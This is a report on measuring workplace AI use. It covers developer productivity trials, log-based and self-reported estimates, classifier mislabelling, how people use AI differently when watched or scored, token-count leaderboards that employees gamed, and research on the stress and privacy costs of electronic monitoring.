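Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The programmers described each task first, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for it. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

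The programmers timed their own tasks accurately. On tasks that also had usable screen recordings, their times gave a slowdown of 24% and the recordings gave 25%. Their forecasts of how long each task would take also correlated with the actual times, at about 0.6. They went wrong when they had to compare a task with how it would have gone without AI. The insurer can therefore ask Ana how long a letter took her, but should be more skeptical of her estimate of how much time the assistant saved.

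Logs could also have misled an employer in this trial, because code volume and continued use would both have looked encouraging. When programmers could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for a task of the same expected length, though this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.16). After the study, 69% kept using the AI code editor that most of them had worked with. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can make code wordier without making it do more, and that people can split the same work into more pull requests.

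The 19% slowdown applies to AI tools from early 2025, and METR's later results suggest a speedup. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues report a second experiment, which started in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect because their intervals include zero.

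METR thinks these figures understate the benefit of AI. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without it, so the experiment lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Some programmers declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

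METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. The study randomly assigned participants either a newer AI model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from changing models, not the whole gain from using AI, and it comes from a pilot with a single task.

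### Why neither self-report nor a log is automatically the truth

People overestimated their gains from AI in one trial, and the estimate METR made from its own logs was probably too high as well. In February 2026, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. METR divided that estimate by the time staff had spent, which it calculated by counting every ten-minute period in which they typed a message.

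The resulting time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. When METR asked several of these staff for their own estimates, all gave lower figures. METR calls the log-based result a soft upper bound for several reasons. It could check the model against only 34 human estimates, and the model overestimated the time in most of those cases. The model also tended to count work as successful when someone quit a session without complaining. Staff would never have done some of the tasks by hand.

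Other organizations have found similar problems in their own data. Epoch AI warns that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, so the time needed to reproduce their exact output without AI overstates the time saved. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates from Claude conversations leave out the time people spend on a task outside the chat.

Anthropic's figures on its own programmers differ even more. The programmers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, according to The Decoder, while the median employee in an internal survey estimated a fourfold boost to output. Anthropic thinks eight is almost certainly too high an estimate of the boost, and that the real figure is slightly below four. METR (2026) shows how eight times as much code can mean a much smaller overall gain. If programmers used to spend half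 their time coding and AI didn't help with the other half, one standard economic formula gives a gain of 8 to the power of 0.5, or 2.83 times. If the new code is also wordier than the old, the gain is smaller still.

Two sources that agree may share the same mistake. METR asked survey respondents about value in three ways, and the answers correlated moderately, but METR notes that this correlation can't establish whether people's perceptions are accurate. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated the change in value.

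A second language model would be a poor check on the insurer's first one, because both might mistake short prompts for delegation. The insurer would learn more by taking a sample of letters, asking staff right after each one whether they had decided on the refund before seeing the draft, and comparing the drafts with the letters sent. Where this evidence disagrees with the first model's label, a reviewer can read the case to find out whether the label is wrong or the employee has forgotten when they decided.

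### Workload and job type

A label can be accurate and still reveal little about how people choose to work. Say both of the insurer's regional teams fully delegate 30% of routine apologies and 5% of disputed cases. Routine apologies are 80% of the northern team's work and 20% of the southern team's:

- Northern team: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
- Southern team: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The northern team seems to delegate two and a half times as much as the other team, but the whole difference comes from the mix of complaints it receives. The insurer should compare the teams on the same type of complaint, or recalculate both totals as if both teams received the same mix.

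Workload is harder to deal with because it can change how people actually use AI. In the experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues, programmers with less time handed over more of their work, so a rise in full delegation during busy weeks doesn't prove that the label is faulty. It would be more worrying if the label added nothing to what the insurer could already predict from the number of complaints per person. METR's transcript study had a related ambiguity. For one employee, the amount of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the model's time estimates. This is reassuring if the estimates are meant to reflect how much work people complete, but less so if they only track the amount of code.

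Employers should also check what work the logs don't record. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the usual speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speedup is 2.5 times. An estimate based on the transcripts would be 4 times, because they cover only the coding.

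### Quality and errors

Finally, the insurer can test whether the label predicts anything it cares about. It could take the labels from March, have experts review a random sample of the letters without seeing the labels, and compare error rates within each type of complaint.

Checking whether fully delegated letters contain more errors requires a large sample, partly because the classifier mislabels some conversations. Suppose 10% of fully delegated letters contain an error, compared with 5% of the others. If the classifier labeled every conversation correctly, about 435 letters in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. But nearly half the letters it flags as fully delegated are not, so the flagged group's error rate is only about 7.6%, and the unflagged group's is about 5.2%. Detecting this smaller gap takes roughly 1,500 letters in each group.

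If the label doesn't predict errors, it may still measure delegation correctly, since delegating to an accurate assistant does little harm, but the insurer would have no reason to use it as a warning sign. Finding that the label predicts errors doesn't prove that it measures delegation. New employees may delegate more and also make more mistakes for unrelated reasons, so the comparison should account for experience.

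An organization should check its AI measure against an outcome from as late in the process as possible. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. AI coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to the amount of software that firms produced. With agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. An employer that checked its AI measure only against the amount of code written would have missed this shortfall.

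### Changes that break a time series

Even a measure that passes every test in March may be misleading by June, because the software and the people in the data change.

A new version of the assistant can change both how staff work and how accurately the classifier measures it. If it writes better letters, staff may delegate more. If it also asks fewer questions before drafting, conversations become shorter and the classifier may make more mistakes. A rise in the false-alarm rate from 20% to 30% would raise the complaints team's measured rate from 34% to 42%, even if staff worked as before. Rerunning the classifier on old conversations would not reveal this, because they contain the old assistant's answers, so reviewers have to label new ones. Lee also recommends measuring whether people's skill in using an AI carries over to new versions. Ana, for example, may know where the old assistant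 tended to get deadlines wrong but have to learn the new one's weaknesses from scratch.

Changes to the assistant's defaults can have an even larger effect. For example, the assistant might start drafting a reply whenever someone opens a complaint. If Ana ignores the draft and writes her own letter, the log contains a complete draft and no decisions from her, so the classifier could easily label the task full delegation.

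AI can also move into other applications. Suppose staff have 100 conversations a week with the assistant, of which 20 are truly full delegation, and the email program then gains a "write reply" button. If 15 of those 20 requests move to the button, the chat log contains 5 cases in 85 conversations. The measured share of full delegation falls from 20% to 6%, although staff delegate as much as before. Time records can also become unreliable when people start running several agents at once. Some programmers in METR's second experiment found it hard to report how long a task took because they worked on something else while they waited for the agent.

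When staff opt out of data collection, the average can change even if nobody's habits do. Suppose a department has 100 people with equal numbers of conversations, and 80 of them fully delegate 10% of their conversations while the other 20 fully delegate 60%. The average is 20%. If ten of the heavy delegators opt out, the average among the remaining 90 people falls to about 16%. METR's second experiment had the same problem when enthusiastic AI users chose not to take part.

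The insurer can prevent some of these errors by keeping a dated list of every change to the assistant, the classifier and the data collection. When the classifier changes, it can run both versions on the same conversations for a few weeks to see how much of the difference in results comes from the new classifier. When the assistant changes, it can give the new version to randomly chosen teams first and compare them with the rest. If neither is possible, the chart should have a gap in the line at the date of the change.

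The insurer can at least calculate how much the people who opted out could change the average. The ten missing employees might delegate none of their conversations or all of them, so the average for the whole department must lie between 14% and 24%. That range includes the true 20% and is too wide to support a claim that delegation has fallen.

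## Do people use AI differently when they are watched or scored?

Some staff respond to measurement by opting out, while others stay in the data but change how they work. If Ana learns that her manager can see how often she follows the assistant, she might follow it less to look independent. If her manager praises heavy users, she might send requests she doesn't need. The same logging system could therefore lower or raise the insurer's figures.

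### What happened at the Hawthorne works

The Hawthorne effect is named after a factory near Chicago where Western Electric made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in several departments to see how it affected output. According to legend, output rose whenever the engineers changed the lights, even when they made the room darker, because the workers were responding to the attention.

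Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, recovered the original lighting data, which researchers had believed lost, and did not find that output rose whenever the lighting changed. The engineers always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed. Output rose the next day, but it also rose on Mondays when nobody had touched the lights. Output also fell when the tests stopped for the summer, as it tended to do every summer. Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect, because output responded more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight.

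The later Hawthorne experiments are no clearer. From 1927, five women assembled telephone relays in a separate test room, and their output rose by roughly 30%. But the researchers also gave them rest breaks and shorter hours, tied their pay to the output of their small group, and replaced two of them partway through. Any of these changes could have raised output even if no one had been watching. In another room, men wiring telephone switchboards held their output down to a level the group considered fair, even though an observer sat with them. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) cites later studies of a machine shop where workers restricted their output more when managers were in sight.

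McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) systematically reviewed 19 studies designed to measure the Hawthorne effect, mostly in health research and including eight randomized trials. Most of the studies found some change in behavior, but the reviewers concluded that little is certain about how large the effect is, what causes it or when it occurs. They recommended replacing the single idea of a Hawthorne effect with more specific ones.

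### Recording, evaluation and reward

For AI use at work, it helps to separate three causes:

- **Being recorded.** The assistant stores Ana's prompts, but nobody in particular reads them. She might avoid typing a question that would embarrass her if it ever came out.
- **Being seen by an evaluator.** Ana's team leader can see how often she changes her answer after reading the AI's. She might try to behave in whatever way she thinks the team leader respects.
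- **Being rewarded on a number.** Ana's bonus depends on how many prompts she sends. She now has a reason to send prompts that do nothing for her work.

An employer that introduces logging, a managers' report and a usage target in the same week can't tell which of them changed its staff's behavior. The remedy depends on the cause. If the managers' report is the problem, the employer could stop producing it and still keep the logs.

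### Curtains on a factory floor

Ethan Bernstein studied a mobile phone plant in southern China that employed 14,000 people. The factory was extremely open. Managers could see across floors the length of several football fields, hat colors showed everyone's job and rank, and computer terminals displayed output and quality in real time.

Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the production lines as ordinary workers to learn how people behaved when managers weren't aware of a study. Only three senior managers knew who the students were. Over eleven working days, the students gathered about 800 hours of observations, which they recorded aloud during their breaks. They found that workers made an effort to hide what they did, including by using codes. Some of the hidden behavior was useful, because workers had found better ways to do their jobs than the official procedure.

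Bernstein then tested whether privacy would help. The factory hung curtains around some of its production lines, and he compared them with lines that stayed open. Lines behind curtains produced about 10–15% more defect-free devices per hour, and the gain lasted through the five-month study. The privacy was only for the group, since workers behind a curtain could still see one another. Bernstein suggests that the curtains let workers experiment, share improvements and avoid distraction without putting on a performance for people walking past.

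The factory kept recording every line's output, so the experiment changed who could watch the work, not whether the company measured it. Some of the gain may have come from fewer interruptions, which would have little to do with evaluation. Assembling phones is also far more repetitive than answering complaints. Still, the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the approved method is to have the assistant draft each letter, but Ana gets better results by writing the letter herself and asking the assistant to look for mistakes. If her manager can see every prompt, she may use the approved method and keep quiet about the better one.

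### Following AI less in front of an evaluator

The most direct evidence about AI comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), a field experiment on Upwork, a freelancing website. In July 2025, Almog paid 450 US workers $10 each for a half-hour job sorting images into categories. One later withdrew their data. Workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would rate them afterward, and 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20.

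Almog randomly assigned the workers to three conditions and told each group what the specialist would see:

- In the private condition, the specialist saw only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- In the public condition, the specialist also saw how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's recommendation.
- In the third condition, the specialist saw the same two figures, and Almog had also assured the specialist that every candidate had passed a careful screening and had a strong record on Upwork.

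Workers in all three groups knew that the specialist had been told to favor whoever would be most accurate in another session of the same task with the same AI. A worker who wanted the specialist's favor should therefore have followed the AI whenever it was likely to be right, no matter who was watching.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their final accuracy was also lower when the specialist could see it, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Both differences were statistically significant at the 1% level and similar across demographic groups and levels of experience. If both pairs of figures are shares of all the images, workers made about four fewer switches per 100 images and got nearly three fewer answers right, so most of the switches they didn't make would have corrected a mistake.

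Workers whose reliance on AI was visible tried harder. They spent two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers also did not get better at choosing when to switch.

Almog tried to reassure workers, but those who knew that the specialist had heard about their strong records still relied less on the AI.

To find out what workers were afraid of, Almog let them choose whether he would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment in the public feedback on their Upwork profiles. For some workers, the feedback would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average. The share who chose confidence was 117% higher in that group than among the other workers. Workers seem to have worried more about appearing to distrust their own judgment than about looking lazy or unskilled.

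The workers had some reason to worry. Almog rehired some of them for a second job in which they rated one another. Raters earned more if the person they were eventually paired with was accurate, and a high rating made a pairing more likely, so they had no financial reason to care about AI use in itself. Even so, following three more of the AI's recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than getting one answer wrong did.

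Almog varied what an evaluator could see, but the system stored every answer in all three conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that logging alone makes people use AI less. The wording may matter too, because the specialist saw how often workers *changed their answers*. Some people may have been reluctant to look indecisive, and might have minded less if the figure had shown only how often their final answer agreed with the AI's.

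The insurer can best measure deference by asking Ana for her answer before showing her the AI's, but this creates the same kind of record that made Almog's workers hold back. If her team leader could see individual results, the insurer would probably measure less deference than usual, and Ana would probably write worse letters.

Almog thinks the effect would be larger in an ordinary workplace, where staff are less sure what their evaluators want. He may be right about employers that say little about AI. But his workers had never met the specialist, and the job lasted half an hour. Staff who have worked with a manager for years may know that she doesn't mind them using AI. Evidence from real careers is harder to interpret because the bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain before an election faced public scrutiny and the risk of losing their jobs at the same time.

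In a companion experiment with the same task, Almog found that participants followed the AI less when others would see them do so, even though their income did not depend on what anyone thought of them. This reduced their chance of earning a bonus for accuracy.

### What colleagues think of AI users

*Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,400 people. Participants expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI. Other participants did judge AI users as lazier and less competent than people who had received different help or none. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who rarely used AI preferred candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users preferred candidates who did. The penalty was smaller when AI was clearly useful for the task.

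The same dashboard could therefore have opposite effects in two departments. A complaints handler may be happy to show how much she relies on AI if her team leader uses it all day, but may hide her use if her team leader regards it as cheating.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) examines how AI users would treat their colleagues, rather than how colleagues would judge them. In the study, 248 office workers read scenarios about doing a task with or without AI and rated how likely they would then be to ask a colleague for help. Across 2,444 ratings, they rated themselves less likely to ask after using AI, especially for brainstorming. Staff without management duties were more affected than managers.

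In the scenarios with AI, people were more willing to ask for help when they had used AI in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it. Being seen by a colleague who might help is different from being seen by someone who decides whether to rehire you, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict Almog. A shared chat also gives colleagues something to talk about. Still, Chow and colleagues warn against simply making all AI use visible to the whole team.

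Their participants predicted how they would act in imaginary situations, which is weaker evidence than Almog's record of what people did. If the predictions are right, though, the insurer could also look for staff asking each other for help less often. Ana might stop walking over to a colleague to ask about refunds, and the only trace in the assistant's log would be a few more prompts.

### Token targets and leaderboards

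When a company praises heavy AI use, staff have an incentive to inflate their use. In 2026, several large technology firms tracked or ranked staff by how many tokens they used, and some employees responded by having AI do work that nobody needed. This practice became known as "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking their token consumption, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. One ranking, KiroRank, scored staff on their activity in Kiro, an Amazon platform for software developers. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings. One employee described intense pressure to use the company's AI tools.

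Amazon closed KiroRank on May 29. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff not to use AI just for the sake of it, and said the dashboard had been well meant but had created extra costs.

Accounts differ on how official the ranking was. Human Resources Director's *Amazon's failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) describes Amazon as ranking its own developers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that employees had built the leaderboard, KiroRank, and Amazon told the magazine that it was a test version used by only some staff. A developer worried about her job might not have cared who built it, especially since the company set the weekly target.

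Claudeonomics, Meta's best-known leaderboard, was also an employee's project. It used company data on more than 85,000 people to list the top 250 token users, with titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user used 281 billion. That averages over 100,000 tokens a second, so agents must have produced or processed nearly all of them without anyone reading along.

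The Claudeonomics board closed two days after the press reported on it. Its closing message cited the leak of its data, and Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked. It is therefore wrong to cite the board as a measure that Meta withdrew because staff were gaming it. Staff probably were gaming it, though. Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, that engineers at Meta said people at the top of the board were producing throwaway work.

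Engineers elsewhere described their methods to Gergely in more detail. Each leaves a record that would look healthy on a usage dashboard.

| What the engineer did | Company | How it might look on a dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Asked AI questions that the documentation already answered, and waited longer for the answers | Microsoft | Regular use for finding information |
| Had AI build a prototype of a feature, then threw it away | Microsoft | Experimentation |
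| Gave an agent work that was quicker to do by hand, and watched it fail | Microsoft | Delegation |
| Had AI build something unrelated to the job | Salesforce | A long and complex project |
| Looked up colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average | Salesforce | Typical use for the team |

The Microsoft engineer, who was fairly new, wanted to avoid a reputation for using too little AI rather than to win. At Salesforce, a widget on engineers' computers showed how much they had spent on AI and the minimum the company expected, which at one point was $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another. Anyone could look up a colleague's spending. A target like this can raise low users' figures as well as high users', so removing the few people at the top would not fix the data.

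Meta went further than a leaderboard by announcing that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 and including token use among hundreds of figures in its performance system, according to 龙 in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. How much this affected careers is disputed. WIRED describes a lawsuit filed in July by about two dozen laid-off Meta employees, which alleges that usage correlated with labels such as "AI Native". Meta told WIRED that it had never used these labels in performance reviews and had always judged staff by their contributions, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*.

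In early September, Meta told engineers that it would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate their impact. It said managers should instead consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. The same memo said that AI agents had assisted with 93% of code changes. When use is that common, measuring whether people use AI gives a company little information, even if nobody games the measure.

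Cost was probably at least as important as doubts about the measure in leading companies to stop counting tokens. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI by June. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* reports that Microsoft later introduced spending limits and told its engineers that maximum use was not the goal.

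Amazon still tracks how much its staff use AI. In an October memo, Terk Terkowitz, one of its senior engineers, called token counts and lines of code "deeply flawed" as measures of productivity, but wrote that adoption metrics still correlate well with the outputs that matter. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the memo calls finding AI unhelpful for a task "a finding, not a failing". The memo also encourages managers to compare the lightest and heaviest users on their teams, and to ask why the lightest users use AI so little and whether the heaviest users' output has grown to match their usage.

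This is a more sensible use of the data than a ranking, because someone looks at the work before drawing a conclusion. Terkowitz's correlation is less reassuring, because a correlation that exists while a number has no consequences can weaken once people's reputations depend on the number. Staff also know that their managers will look at both ends of the list, so the middle is still the safest place to be.

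Shopify's experience suggests that a company can show usage figures without staff gaming them much. It built a leaderboard in 2025, then renamed it a usage dashboard to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are working on, which would make pointless spending embarrassing. The company also cuts off access when someone's spending suddenly jumps, and has caught runaway agents that way. But this favorable account comes from Thawar himself, and in September Shopify's chief executive complained of "slop grenades", AI-written emails and code that leave colleagues with more work.

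None of these reports includes an estimate of how many people inflated their usage. They rely on a few employees at each company, most of them anonymous, who were willing to talk to reporters. They do show that the behavior happened at several firms and that Amazon executives took it seriously enough to act. An employer can't use them to correct its own figures, and comparisons of token use between companies in 2026 may include an unknown amount of waste.

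### Mechanics who could see their own figures

Seeing performance figures can change how people work, even if the employer sets no new target. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) reports a field experiment with service mechanics at a large American gas utility. Sensors in the mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already tracked how they spent their time. Supervisors received three daily figures for each mechanic and usually discussed them in person. In four randomly selected work centers, the company let mechanics see their own and their teammates' figures. Seven other centers continued as before.

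The company classified time as productive if it earned revenue, support if it was other necessary work, and nonproductive otherwise. Compared with the control group, mechanics who could see the data reduced their nonproductive time by 11% of its earlier average. They spent most of the time they saved on whatever activity was most convenient, and neither productive nor support time clearly increased on average.

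For example, if a mechanic has 60 nonproductive minutes a day, an 11% reduction frees fewer than seven minutes. That is rarely enough to finish another repair, and it is easier to spend a little longer on paperwork or on the job he is already doing. The company may gain nothing even if his nonproductive figure improves.

Mechanics talked to the researchers' embedded observer much more about not wanting to stand out than about being more productive. One said that the data led people to "conform, not excel". The Salesforce engineers who aimed for slightly above average behaved much the same way. The effect was larger among mechanics who felt unsupported by their supervisors and among those who cared more about external rewards. Bernstein and Li found little evidence that it came from mechanics wanting to compare themselves with others.

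As in Almog's experiment, recording did not change. Supervisors had access to the figures all along, and mechanics and their teammates now gained direct access as well. With only eleven work centers, some local difference could have affected the result, although comparing each center with its own past reduces that risk.

### Whether the reaction fades

Staff may forget that a system is recording them, so their reactions to recording alone probably weaken with time. Their reactions to being scored are less likely to weaken, because every new report reminds them that someone is measuring their AI use.

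The curtain experiment is evidence against assuming that people get used to being watched. The Chinese factory had been open to view long before Bernstein arrived. If workers had stopped reacting to observers, hiding them from view should have made little difference. High turnover weakens this evidence. About 6% of line workers left each month, or roughly half within a year at that rate, so many had not had long to get used to being watched.

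The question is largely open for AI use, and Almog's experiment was too short to answer it. At Meta, employees told WIRED that their token use was still surging after the company dropped it from evaluations, but they had also just begun testing a new agent, so the surge doesn't show that the earlier habit persisted.

### Measuring the reaction

An employer can measure reactivity in its own workplace if it introduces monitoring in stages. Suppose the insurer has told all staff that the assistant keeps logs, and now wants to give team leaders a weekly report on each person's prompts. It could introduce the report in randomly chosen groups of teams at different times and tell each group when its report begins. The figures below are invented and show the average number of weekly prompts per person.

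| Group | January–February | March–April | May–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, report begins in March | 40 | 52 | 46 |
| B, report begins in May | 40 | 42 | 54 |
| C, report begins in July | 40 | 42 | 44 |

Use is growing slowly everywhere, as group C shows. The initial reaction to the report is 10 prompts in both group A (52 − 42) and group B (54 − 44). By May and June, group A is only 2 prompts above group C (46 − 44), so most of its reaction has faded. Someone who looked only at group A would see a lasting rise from 40 to 46 and credit all 6 prompts to the report.

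This design has to end before group C gets its report, because after that no group is left to compare with. Staff in group C may also hear about the report from colleagues and start sending more prompts early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Even if the number of prompts returns to normal, people may not be working normally again, because they may have found an easier way to satisfy their team leader.

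**Random visibility** is closer to Almog's method. For each letter, the assistant could truthfully tell Ana either that her team leader will see whether she changed her answer or that only the team's total will be visible. The insurer would compare how often she switches under the two messages. Reliably detecting a drop as large as Almog's would take about 1,700 decisions with each message, or ten months of Ana's and Ben's combined work, so more staff would have to take part. Ana might become cautious about every letter after being told a few times that her team leader will see her choice. Assigning the messages to whole teams avoids this but requires more decisions, because members of a team tend to behave alike.

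Neither design can measure the effect of being recorded, because both rely on the log for data on what people do. If the insurer did not log half the teams, it would have nothing to compare with the logs from the other half.

For that, the insurer needs **records made for another purpose**. Its case system keeps every letter and its date, and would do so without the assistant. If logging began in randomly chosen teams first, the insurer could compare how quickly those teams and the others closed complaints, how many complaints customers reopened, and how closely the letters followed the assistant's usual wording. A difference would suggest that logging had changed how people worked.

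The same records can reveal inflated usage. If prompts per person rise by half after the insurer announces a target, but the number, quality and speed of letters stay the same, the extra prompts probably did little for customers. They might still have helped staff learn, so the insurer should check a sample of the work before accusing anyone of gaming the target. The comparison works only while nobody is scored on the case records. If the insurer started rewarding quickly closed complaints, staff could close them too early, and the insurer would need another record to detect this.

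## What does this monitoring cost staff, and what protects them?

An employer that studies how its staff react to monitoring usually wants to correct its data. Staff have other concerns, such as who can read what they typed and what might happen to them as a result. Bernstein (2017), in *Making Transparency Transparent*, argues that management research has mostly taken the observer's side. He compares asking when observing employees improves their performance with asking when being observed improves your own. The two questions are logically the same, but people tend to answer the first by thinking about learning and control, and the second by thinking about privacy.

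### What prompts reveal

Unlike badge data or email counts, a prompt log keeps Ana's words, including words she never meant another person to read. In one month, her log might contain:

- a question about a basic insurance term that she is embarrassed not to know after eight years in the job
- a request to polish an email asking for Tuesdays off for chemotherapy
- three drafts of a complaint about her team leader, none of which she sent
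- her résumé, pasted in beside a competitor's job advertisement

The company's email archive would contain only the chemotherapy message, and only the version she sent.

A year of Ana's basic questions amounts to a dated list of what she doesn't know, even though any one of them reveals little about her. Few managers had such a list before, and fewer had time to read one for every employee. A language model can now search the whole company's prompts in an afternoon for signs that someone is ill, unhappy or about to resign. The log also contains information about people who never used the assistant, such as customers and the team leader mentioned in Ana's drafts.

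Staff can protect themselves by asking fewer questions or by asking them elsewhere. Bernstein warns that closer observation may lead people to hide more. If Ana takes her embarrassing question to a chatbot on her phone and pastes in part of a complaint to explain it, the insurer learns less about how she works and a customer's details leave the company.

### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Two research teams published meta-analyses of electronic monitoring in 2022. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 233 effect sizes from 70 independent samples. The other team's 2022 analysis found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. The figures below come from a smaller, earlier version of that analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital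 Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), which covered 73 samples and 17,512 people.

The table gives correlations with monitoring, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Siegel and colleagues (2022) | Ravid and colleagues (2020 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) |
| Stress | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) |
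| Job satisfaction | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) |
| Behavior that harms the employer, such as deliberate slacking | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) | Not reported separately |
| Feeling that the employer invades one's privacy | Not studied | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) |

These average effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff, and you pick one monitored and one unmonitored employee at random. With a correlation of 0.11, the monitored one would be more stressed about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if monitoring made no difference. Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects still matter because people may be monitored for many hours a day over many years. The effect also varies widely between studies. They estimate that the true correlation with stress lies between about −0.07 and 0.29 in roughly two-thirds of settings, so some kinds of monitoring may cause no stress.

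The evidence that monitoring causes the stress is mixed. Field studies found a correlation of 0.16 between the two, and laboratory studies found 0.00. Many of the laboratory tasks were trivial. In one, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is unlikely to reproduce the strain of being monitored throughout a career. But field studies often compare different jobs, and simple, repetitive jobs are easier to monitor and may be less satisfying even without monitoring.

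Telling staff about the monitoring seems to help in some respects. In studies that compared more and less open monitoring, Ravid and colleagues found that openness correlated at 0.38 with job satisfaction, though with only four samples the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Openness also correlated with a stronger sense of fairness (0.22), as did giving people some control over how or when the employer monitors them (0.26). Only two studies had tested whether openness reduces stress, too few to combine, so these results don't show that a clear privacy notice makes monitoring harmless.

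The stated purpose may matter too. In the 2020 analysis, monitoring for safety or administration correlated at 0.20 with performance of the main task, and monitoring to appraise performance correlated at 0.08. Monitoring with no stated purpose correlated at −0.05, which could be chance. Stress rose by similar amounts whatever the purpose, but no study had measured stress under monitoring for staff development. Siegel and colleagues found no clear differences by purpose. They left out studies of hospital hand-washing, where monitoring targets one simple behavior. Such studies could make safety monitoring look more effective than it would be in an office.

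Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring was much more strongly linked to lower satisfaction when it came with performance targets (−0.25, compared with −0.08 without them). The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when the system gave feedback and −0.02 when it didn't, but this difference may have more to do with the setting than with the feedback. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from real workplaces.

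Some newer research is more positive about monitoring. In *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025) collected data twice from 223 employees in China and concluded that monitoring improved performance, partly by raising employees' confidence in their abilities. This is one study against dozens, and confident employees who perform well may view monitoring more favorably to begin with.

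Half of the studies Siegel and colleagues included date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centers or laboratories. This research doesn't settle how people feel about an employer storing their conversations with an AI. It also provides almost no evidence on whether reporting on teams instead of individuals reduces stress, because Ravid and colleagues found only two studies that compared levels of detail.

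### The dispute over Microsoft's Productivity Score

In November 2020, critics objected to Productivity Score, a Microsoft tool that rated how far an organization had adopted the company's office software. The organization received up to 100 points in each of eight categories, for a maximum of 800. Five categories covered people's activity: communication, meetings, content collaboration, teamwork and mobility. The other three covered the condition of devices, networks and applications.

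The preview version of Microsoft's Productivity Score showed employees' names and their actions over 28 days alongside the organization's score. This alarmed Wolfie Christl, a privacy researcher, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft turns down individual tracking in workplace software following outcry*. Neowin's *Microsoft is changing its Productivity Score in response to privacy concerns* quotes him as saying that employers could use the product as a "full-fledged workplace surveillance tool".

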